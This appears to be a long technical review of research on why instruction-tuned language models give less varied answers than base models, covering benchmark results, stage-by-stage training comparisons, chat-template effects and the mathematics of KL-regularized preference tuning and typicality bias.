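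On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 different answers in ten attempts, and GPT-4o gave 2.9. Smaller models often gave more. Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.7 different answers at two billion parameters and 3.0 at 27 billion. Meta's Llama models ranged from 6.7 at one billion to 2.5 at 70 billion, with 3.2 at 405 billion. Some of the smaller models' extra answers were poor. When Zhang and colleagues scored variety and quality together out of ten, the one-billion-parameter Llama model got 2.8, less than GPT-4o's 3.3.

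Eight of the researchers wrote their own answers to 100 of the prompts. As a group, their answers varied more than those of the three leading models they were compared with, even though all eight people worked or studied at the same institution. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while five sampled responses from GPT-4o all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid.

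As Zhang and colleagues point out, any one of those people would probably name the same car every time they were asked. GPT-4o's answers were consistent in the way one person's would be, which is a problem only if they are supposed to represent a population. *NoveltyBench* includes no base models or SFT-only versions of the assistants, so it shows how varied the outputs of finished products were in early 2025 but not what caused that level of variety.

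### Similarity between different models

If many assistants give the same answer, a user can't get more variety by switching between them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Within a single model, the average cosine similarity between responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

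These similarities are much higher than those for randomly paired responses, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But random pairs answer different requests, so almost any two responses on the same topic will score higher. Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in responses from 43 of the original models. Pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.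 Some convergence remains, but much of the original figure comes from both responses answering the same question.

The two papers also differ on the best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted metaphors from 25 models and saw two main groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to, 90% of the original responses they examined mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The answers were even more concentrated on the river than the two groups suggested, although many rarer metaphors also appeared. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so this example exaggerates how alike the models are in general.

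In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reported similar results for 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which wrote metaphors about all 12 topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805. When the topic was time, 80% of responses included a river. Some models listed several metaphors, and among responses that gave only one, the share was 85%.

Nobody knows whether people would give more varied responses to this prompt. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus and may be just as popular with human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but they suspected that most of their crowd workers' responses were AI-generated and did not use them as a baseline. Neither paper compares the assistants with their own base or SFT versions, so the similarity between models could come from shared training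 text, imitation of other models' outputs, or similar preference data.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that gives the same answer every time may still have information about the alternatives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so it was responding to the instruction and not just favouring a letter. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single response, it gave 70% and 30%.

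To measure such errors, Jang and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no answers in common. If a model always outputs A when the target is 70/30, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Across five tasks, prompts for one draw at a time from GPT-4o had average distances between 0.43 and 0.52, even when they included a warning about the model's bias or a procedure for drawing at random. Prompts for the whole distribution averaged 0.03.

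The random procedures failed because they depend on a random number, and GPT-4o could not generate one. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52%. Models from five other families also returned certain numbers disproportionately often.

Raising the temperature within the allowed range doesn't fix this. On some targets, the log probabilities of the two most likely answers differed by 14, which makes one answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the other. At temperature T, the difference becomes 14/T. A 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so T would have to be about 16.5, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

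In these tests the prompt had already stated the probabilities, so the model mostly had to repeat them. Survey questions are a harder test because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different personas. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking for the distribution in a single request, with no personas, reduced the average distance to 0.22, which is still a large error.

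They also repeated some of the questions 50 times with the same persona. In 57% of cases, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. One person might also do that, but each persona had only six attributes, including age, income and political party, and people who share all six still disagree.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its base version isn't public. To see what tuning changes, Jang and colleagues compared three open base models with their finished versions on a different set of five targets. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Each base model also missed two of the five targets by a wide margin. On one target, a 70/30 split, the finished Llama model did better than its base.

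Mistral's developers describe its tuning as SFT without RLHF, so preference tuning cannot be the whole explanation, though it does seem to be part of it. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, and its average distance rose from 0.32 after SFT to 0.41 after DPO.

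## Which stage of training causes the narrowing?

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation, without RLHF, but in 2022 researchers blamed RLHF for the model's repetitive outputs. Training by imitation can also make outputs less varied. Later experiments found the largest loss of variety at SFT in some cases and at preference tuning in others. The choice of SFT examples seems to explain much of the difference.

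### The text-davinci-002 episode

A researcher at Conjecture, an AI safety company, found that text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer every time to odd questions such as "Are bugs real?" It usually replied that there was no single answer, and many of the tokens in that reply had a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense.

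The researcher attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI had instead fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on sample responses that people had rated highly. Few readers questioned the attribution, and OpenAI's public descriptions made it easy to assume that this was the RLHF model from the InstructGPT paper. The researcher later published a correction.

OpenAI's method falls between SFT and preference tuning. It trains the model only to imitate examples, as in SFT, but uses human ratings to choose them. If raters consistently favour one style of answer, that style will dominate the examples, and the model's outputs can become narrower without any reward model or reinforcement learning.

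Another researcher at Conjecture then compared the base model code-davinci-002 with two related tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and it did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. On a fifth prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy, although text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer that one with a number.

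The second researcher suggested that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, might explain this. The penalty limits how far entropy can fall, but only weakly when β is small.

One critic replied that next-token entropy was the wrong measure, because a model can have many plausible next words at every step and still end every story in the same place. In an extreme case reportedly seen by OpenAI staff, a model trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment took every story towards a wedding party. The critic also found text-davinci-003 far harder to steer than text-davinci-002 when writing poetry. The second researcher agreed that the effect was hard to measure, and had tried comparing embeddings, but these placed similar answers far apart. The researcher added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report did show lower entropy after RLHF. Five prompts for random numbers could not settle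 the question.

### Attempts to separate the stages

The view that only preference tuning is responsible remained common. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell state in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) that RLHF and DPO reduce diversity and that SFT does not. They rely partly on the summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues, which used the SFT model as its baseline and so couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

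In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the effect of each step. They trained a series of models under controlled conditions and measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from that of complete outputs. SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently.

Karouzos and colleagues cite that result as evidence that the reward step causes narrowing in creative tasks, while *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that SFT alone can do so. Both readings can be true, since one stage may affect next-token predictions more and another may affect complete outputs more.

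For reasoning problems, the evidence suggests that SFT causes the narrowing. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has the same pass@1, but its pass@10 is also 50% because more attempts don't help. Dang and colleagues found that pass@1 improved during SFT while pass@k fell rapidly, and that later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k.

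For story writing, by contrast, Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Peeperkorn and colleagues that found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO. The stage that appears responsible can also depend on how diversity is measured. Shypula and colleagues report that preference tuning reduces variety in form but preserves variety in content.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of stages, using the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of three training routes that start from the same base model.

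The Think route trains the model to reason before it answers. For SFT, the developers used about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied DPO with about 200,000 pairs of responses, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct route has the same three stages but trains the model to answer directly, and its SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. The RL-Zero route skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

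Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. The table gives the change in SBERT distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
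| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety at SFT and very little at DPO. Instruct lost less at SFT and much more at DPO. Each finished model kept a little over a third of the base model's variety.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where variety is lost depends on the SFT data and not on the method alone, since both routes apply the same methods in the same order. In their account, two teachers with related training answer similarly, so a model that imitates them learns a narrow range of responses. By the time DPO begins, the preferred and rejected responses both resemble the model's usual answer, so DPO has little to change. With broader SFT data, more variety remains until DPO, which then removes it.

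The size of the DPO effect fits this account. DPO removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points (37%), but only 4 of Think's remaining 38 (11%). However, the two routes used different preference data, which could also explain the gap. Instruct's data included multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. Karouzos and colleagues think the earlier SFT matters more than these differences, but they did not test this by swapping the preference data between the routes.

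A larger complication is that Instruct's SFT started from the SFT version of the Think model, not from the base model. In training order, average variety changed as follows.

| Model | Share of the base model's variety |
|---|---|
| Base | 100% |
| Think after SFT | 38% |
| Instruct after SFT | 62% |
| Instruct after DPO | 39% |
| Instruct after reinforcement learning | 34% |

The 38-point loss at Instruct's SFT stage is therefore a 62-point fall followed by a 24-point recovery. The second round of SFT increased variety on 13 of the 15 tasks. This is good evidence that SFT on different examples can make a narrow model more varied. But it doesn't show how much variety the base model would have lost if the developers had trained it on the Instruct examples directly.

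The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct route, SFT caused the larger loss on nine tasks and DPO on six. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, SFT removed 73% of the base model's variety and DPO removed 4%. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will output, SFT removed 9% and DPO removed 63%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO increased variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37 points.

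Reasoning before answering might also have reduced the variety of Think's answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model would answer at once. On 12 of the 15 tasks, this recovered at most about a sixth of the variety that the finished Think model had lost, which suggests that most of the narrowing on those tasks is a lasting effect of training rather than a result of reasoning first.

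Summaries of Reddit posts were an exception. Without the reasoning, their SBERT distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, beating reference summaries 13% of the time instead of 38%, so some of the extra variety probably came from errors. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that removing the reasoning does not restore variety on any task, which is too strong given these results.

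All of this evidence comes from one model family at one size. The SFT data for the two routes also differed in several ways, including the number of teachers, whether it included reasoning, and the kinds of task. A cleaner test would train copies of the same base model on the same prompts and vary only the number of teachers. None of the three routes applies DPO directly to the base model, so the results can't show how much variety preference tuning would remove without SFT before it.

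### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct routes rewards answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions to math problems. It is not preference tuning, which also rewards one acceptable answer over another.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 40%. A check for correctness gives both methods the same reward, so the optimal model under the objective with a KL penalty makes both more likely by the same factor. If the penalty is weak, errors almost disappear and the result is about 67% A and 33% B, which is the same two-to-one ratio as before. If annotators prefer A, a reward fitted to their preferences also shifts the balance toward A.

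Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can still reduce variety in practice. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses models that settle on a few solutions and neglect other valid ones, and whose pass@k falls as training continues. Olmo 3's developers used no KL penalty at this stage, so a model that always chose method A would score as well as one that also used method B.

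RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that this kind of training is nearly harmless, because most of the RL-Zero models had not improved much, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, those models got between 50% and 61% of answers right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

A longer training run on code is a better test. It raised the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt from 2% to 67%. The programs were still slightly more varied than the base model's by SBERT distance, though the correct ones were less varied. The kind of reward also had some effect on variety. Models trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while those trained on code kept 88%.

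### The effect of the chat template

The format of the prompt can reduce the variety of outputs even when the model stays the same. Developers usually train assistants with a chat template, which marks where the user's message starts and ends and where the assistant's answer should begin. Yun and colleagues gave five tuned models the same requests with and without their templates.

Plain requests, without the template, produced more varied responses in 41 of 45 comparisons across five models and nine tasks. When Yun and colleagues asked for 1,024 random news headlines, the headlines written with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while the plain request produced a mix that included sport, health and politics. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety.

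One of the five models was the version of Tülu 3 trained with SFT but not DPO. On story prompts, the average distance between its responses was 0.52 with the template and 0.62 without it, compared with 0.33 and 0.42 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The template effect therefore doesn't require preference tuning. With the template, the Tülu model was the most varied of the five on all nine tasks, which would fit later stages reducing variety further. But the models came from different developers and had different base models, so this comparison is weak evidence about the stages.

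Yun and colleagues suggest that tuned models learn to associate the template with a narrow set of responses. They found that the template lowers next-token entropy, especially early in the answer, where the opening can determine much of what follows. Yang and colleagues found a related effect in base models, whose branching factor falls when the prompt includes tokens typical of a tuned model's answers.

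The template effect complicates comparisons between base models and assistants. If a researcher gives the base model plain text and the assistant a chat template, the difference in variety reflects both the training and the format. Dropping the template to recover variety can make the assistant worse at some tasks. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned models with different formats and found that using the same format in training and testing was important for mathematics and for following precise instructions, but mattered little for questions of fact.

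### SFT can also increase variety

Skobelev and colleagues argue that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. They use a ratio, R, which is above 1 if a model is more repetitive than a target population and below 1 if it is more varied.

They consider what would happen if a developer repeated the same fine-tuning many times with fresh samples of data. If p(y) is the target probability of answer y, and b(y) is the average error in the model's probability for it, then

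average R = 1 + [V + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y)] / C(target)

V is the variance of the model's probabilities between training runs, summed over all answers, and C(target) is the population's collision probability. V and the squared errors can only raise R. The last term in the brackets can be positive or negative, depending on whether the errors favour answers that are already common.

Suppose the target is 80% coffee and 20% tea, so C(target) is 0.68. If half of the training runs give 90/10 and half give 70/30, the average matches the target, so the errors b(y) are zero. But V is 0.02, so the average R is 1.03. Random variation between runs has made the models slightly too repetitive on average. If every run gives 60/40, V is zero, the squared errors add up to 0.08, and the last term is −0.24. R is 0.76, so the models are too varied.

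Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the mismatch:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

C(model) is the model's collision probability, and KL uses natural logarithms. Because C depends only on pairs of answers, C(model) and C(target) can differ by at most the total variation distance between the model's pairs and the target's pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. The two answers in a pair are independent, so the divergence for pairs is twice that for single answers, and the bound becomes the square root of KL(target ‖ model).

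SFT reduces KL(target ‖ model), because its average loss equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the target. As the model approaches the lowest possible loss on the population's answers, the variety of its answers must approach the population's. For example, if the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities of the model and the population can differ by at most 0.1.

The researchers first tested this on two artificial languages with known probabilities, training 10,000 small models on each. Some models were too varied and others too repetitive. The researchers then fine-tuned four assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families on real answers to three large social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of the listed answers.

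Before this fine-tuning, three of the four assistants were too repetitive on every survey, with a median R between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level. A small amount of fine-tuning raised its median R to 2.22 on one survey, and more data then lowered it. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median R for every model on every survey was within 10% of 1.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect on programming. Before it, the median R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with the Qwen models too varied and the Gemma models too repetitive. After fine-tuning on human-written programs, the medians for all four models moved closer to 1. These experiments started with models already trained as assistants, so they show that SFT can correct a mismatch on a particular task, but not which earlier stage caused it.

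The theory also helps to explain the results for Olmo 3. If SFT pulls a model towards the variety of its examples, its effect depends on who or what wrote them. The survey models learned from thousands of people, while Olmo 3 Think learned from two other models. One of those teachers, DeepSeek-R1, had already been through reinforcement learning. The teachers may therefore have lost some variety during their own later training and passed that narrowing on to Olmo 3 through SFT. Comparing stages within Olmo 3 can't detect this, because the inherited narrowing appears as an effect of SFT.

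Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more preference data does not remove the causes of narrowing in preference tuning. SFT aims to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so a large enough sample from a varied population should produce a varied model. Preference tuning has a different target, which can be narrow even if the reward perfectly reflects the annotators' choices.

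## Why would preference tuning concentrate probability on few answers?

Preference tuning pushes a model towards the distribution that earns the most reward after the KL penalty. In the exact formula for this distribution, reward appears in the exponent, so a small difference in reward can become a large difference in probability. How much this narrows the model's outputs depends on the strength of the penalty and on the reference model. Training can also end up some distance from this optimum, with more or less variety.

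### The best possible tuned model

For a single prompt, preference tuning maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and the rest is the KL penalty with strength β. The model that maximises J is the one on which DPO is built:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

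To see why nothing beats π*, solve for the reward, as in DPO: r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel. What remains is an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so every other model scores lower.

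Dividing the optimal probability of answer A by that of answer B removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers A to B and the reward fits their choices exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model the reward gap is then ln(p/(1 − p)), and

tuned odds = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The annotators' odds are raised to the power 1/β, so they are unchanged at β = 1 and raised to the tenth power at β = 0.1.

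### From a majority to near certainty

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent 1/β is between 10 and 100. In their main example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, 20% prefer the other, and β is 0.1. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the tuned model's odds of giving the preferred answer are 4^10, or about a million to one. The entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.00002 bits.

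Smaller majorities have large effects too. The table gives the majority answer's share in the optimal tuned model, again starting from an even reference.

| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

These figures apply when rewards are in Bradley–Terry units. Only the ratio r/β matters, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. DPO fixes the units because its loss contains the Bradley–Terry formula. In RLHF, a developer can rescale the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning, and it is then hard to predict from a β of 0.05 alone how much the model's outputs will narrow.

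The same arithmetic applies to choices unrelated to opinion. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry, which reasons directly from the figure, and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates lead to the answer, a model that uses them 40% of the time will almost certainly try them at least once in ten attempts. At β = 0.1, the optimal tuned model uses them 1.7% of the time, so it has about a 16% chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts.

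Slocum and colleagues also argue that the optimal model will use one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people have no strong preference between them. This is true if people slightly prefer one and β is small enough, but not if they are exactly indifferent, because then the reward gap is zero and the synonyms keep their reference odds. An error in the reward model has the same effect as a real preference, since both enter the formula as a difference in reward.

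Odds of 4^10 correspond to a log-probability gap of 13.9, close to the gap of 14 that Jang and colleagues found between GPT-4o's two most likely answers on some prompts. When the prompt asked for a uniform choice between options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. OpenAI hasn't published the rewards or the penalty used to train GPT-4o, so the similarity between the two gaps isn't evidence that this mechanism produced the one in GPT-4o.

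### Tuning can also raise entropy

Under this formula, tuning can also raise entropy. Suppose the reference model answers coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, while 90% of annotators prefer tea. At β = 1, the tuned odds of coffee to tea are 9 × 1/9 = 1. The tuned model gives each answer half the time, and its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

A weaker penalty moves the tuned model past an even split and towards tea. At β = 0.5 it answers tea 90% of the time and coffee 10%, which reverses the reference model's probabilities and leaves them just as concentrated. At β = 0.1 the odds in favour of tea are 9^9, or almost 400 million, to one.

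In GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the balance point has a general formula. Two answers end up equally likely when

β = (r_B − r_A) / (ln π_ref(A) − ln π_ref(B))

The researchers tested this in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was less likely under the reference model. The formula gave β ≈ 0.132 as the point where the two answers would be equally likely. After training, the model favoured the lower-reward answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward answer at β = 0.10, as predicted.

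Entropy can rise even under a very weak penalty if several good answers have the same reward. Suppose a reference model gives one bad answer 90% of the time and each of ten good answers 1% of the time. Tuning that removes the bad answer leaves the ten good ones equally likely, and entropy rises from 0.8 bits to 3.3. So an increase in variety, such as the one DPO produced in Olmo 3's answers to school maths problems, doesn't contradict the theory.

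### The reference model's imbalance

Xiao and colleagues show that setting β to 1 would not solve the problem, because the exponent is not its only cause. At β = 1 the tuned odds are the reference odds multiplied by the annotators' odds, so the tuned model matches the annotators only if the reference model gives the competing answers equal probability. This mismatch remains even with an oracle reward model, one that represents human preferences perfectly, whereas earlier explanations had blamed reward models that were too simple or had overfitted their data.

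For example, suppose the reference model answers coffee 99% of the time and 60% of annotators prefer tea. The optimal tuned model then depends on β as follows.

| β | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.01 | under 0.0001% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the annotators' preferences barely change the model's output, and at β = 0.01 the model almost never answers "coffee", which 40% of them prefer. A β of about 0.081 would reproduce the 60/40 split. But a pair of answers with different reference odds or a different split among annotators would need a different β, and developers normally use one value for every prompt.

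Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the tuned model gives almost no probability to the answer a minority prefers. An answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after tuning, whatever its reward. To see how unbalanced real reference models are, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and from OPT-1.3B and calculated each response's share of the pair's total probability. The shares were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more moderate.

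They suspect that length explains part of this. If each extra token has a probability of about one half, a response that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely. This makes the measurement weak evidence about the loss of opinions. A long answer that recommends tea may be very improbable as an exact string, but thousands of other strings also recommend tea, and their probabilities add up. The test did not compare the total probability of all the responses that express a minority view with that of all the responses that don't, which is the comparison that would show how likely the view is to appear.

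### Equally good answers and the forward KL

When two answers have the same reward, the exponential term equals 1, so the tuned odds equal the reference odds. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds at every β. Weakening the penalty lets tuning shift more probability toward high-reward answers, but it does not make a rare good answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

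A popular suggestion is to change the penalty from reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which RLHF uses, to forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The two differ because KL divergence isn't symmetric. Lambert explains the usual intuition that, when a model is fitted to a target distribution, forward KL penalises it wherever the target has probability and the model has little. This encourages the model to cover all the target's peaks, or modes. Reverse KL counts only the regions where the model puts probability, so the model can fit one peak and miss the rest.

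GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition comes from models too simple to match the target. If the target has two peaks and the model is a single bell curve, reverse KL picks one peak and forward KL spreads the curve across both. A flexible model can match both peaks under either form. In preference tuning, moreover, the penalty measures distance from the reference model, and changing it changes the target itself. With a forward penalty the optimum becomes

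π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep their reference odds here too.

When the rewards differ, the forward penalty still favours the winner, but far less sharply. In the 80/20 example with an even reference and β = 0.1, solving for Λ gives 96.5% for the majority answer and 3.5% for the minority one. The reverse penalty leaves the minority answer about 0.0001%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general limit: under a forward penalty, all the answers other than the best one together receive at most

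β × (1 − π_ref(best)) / Δ

where Δ is the reward gap between the best answer and the runner-up. In the example this limit is 3.6%. As β shrinks, the limit shrinks in proportion, so the best answer can still take nearly everything.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage of good answers depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and not on the type of KL. This is right for equally rewarded answers, but for unequal rewards it understates how much the type of KL matters, since users would regularly see an answer with a probability of 3.5% but not one with a probability of 0.0001%. Xiao and colleagues reach a related result for f-divergences, a broad family of penalties that includes both forms of KL. The reference probability is a multiplier in the solution for every penalty in this family, so none of them removes the reference model's imbalance.

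### Does the KL penalty protect variety?

Designers of RLHF described the KL penalty as a safeguard against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a mathematical version of this claim. It proves that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, the optimal tuned model does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

The proof correctly rules out a probability of exactly zero, because an exponential is never zero, but it doesn't rule out very small probabilities. In the 80/20 example, the minority answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, so a user would need about 730,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it once. Entropy depends on how large the probabilities are, so knowing only that they are positive doesn't guarantee a useful minimum entropy.

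The penalty is also small when there are few alternatives. Moving from an even split between two answers to complete certainty produces a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.069 units of reward. The same move raises the average reward by 0.69, ten times as much. GX-Chen and colleagues note that replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus has the same problem, because the ratio of two answers' probabilities still depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards.

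The penalty limits concentration more when there are many good answers. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to tell any of 1,000 jokes. A model that always tells the same one has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9, from the reference model, so if all the jokes have the same reward, the optimal model remains equally likely to tell each one. If 60% of annotators prefer one joke to each of the others, its probability rises from 0.1% to about 5% at β = 0.1. With only two jokes, it would reach 98%. But if 80% prefer it, its probability is 99.9% even among 1,000 jokes.

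So the penalty preserves more variety than maximising reward alone, but less than the reference model has. A β large enough to come close to the reference model's variety would also prevent most of the improvement the developer wants. One remedy researchers have since proposed is to separate the entropy part of the penalty from the rest.

### Typicality bias

The results so far take the annotators' preferences as given, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to a flaw in those preferences. They argue that annotators tend to choose familiar, predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative, and call this *typicality bias*. They draw on findings from psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better written.

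The paper models the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, and the log probability under a base model stands in for how typical the text is. A positive α means that annotators reward typicality for its own sake.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Then they tested whether the response with the higher per-token probability under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

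The estimate of α was positive with both base models, at 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When a response went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical, its predicted chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

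Matching responses on correctness rules out correctness as an explanation, but equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, organisation or completeness. Clear writing may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful, in which case α partly reflects quality. In a further check with five base models and four preference datasets, the models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so it adds little evidence of a human bias.

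Substituting the biased reward into the optimal model gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

In the ordinary KL solution, the reference probability is raised to the power 1. With typicality bias the power exceeds 1, which sharpens the distribution over whole responses in the same way as a low sampling temperature. Among equally useful answers, the odds then shift from their reference values towards the more typical ones. This can happen without any disagreement between annotators, because if they all share the bias, the model narrows towards whatever was already most typical.

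With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, and a 60/40 split between two equally good answers would become 94/6. However, this estimate of α can't be used directly in the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates it from the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response. If both answers are 100 tokens long, the whole-response log probability is 100 times the average, so the equivalent α is 0.0057 and the power is about 1.06. The 60/40 split then becomes only 61/39.

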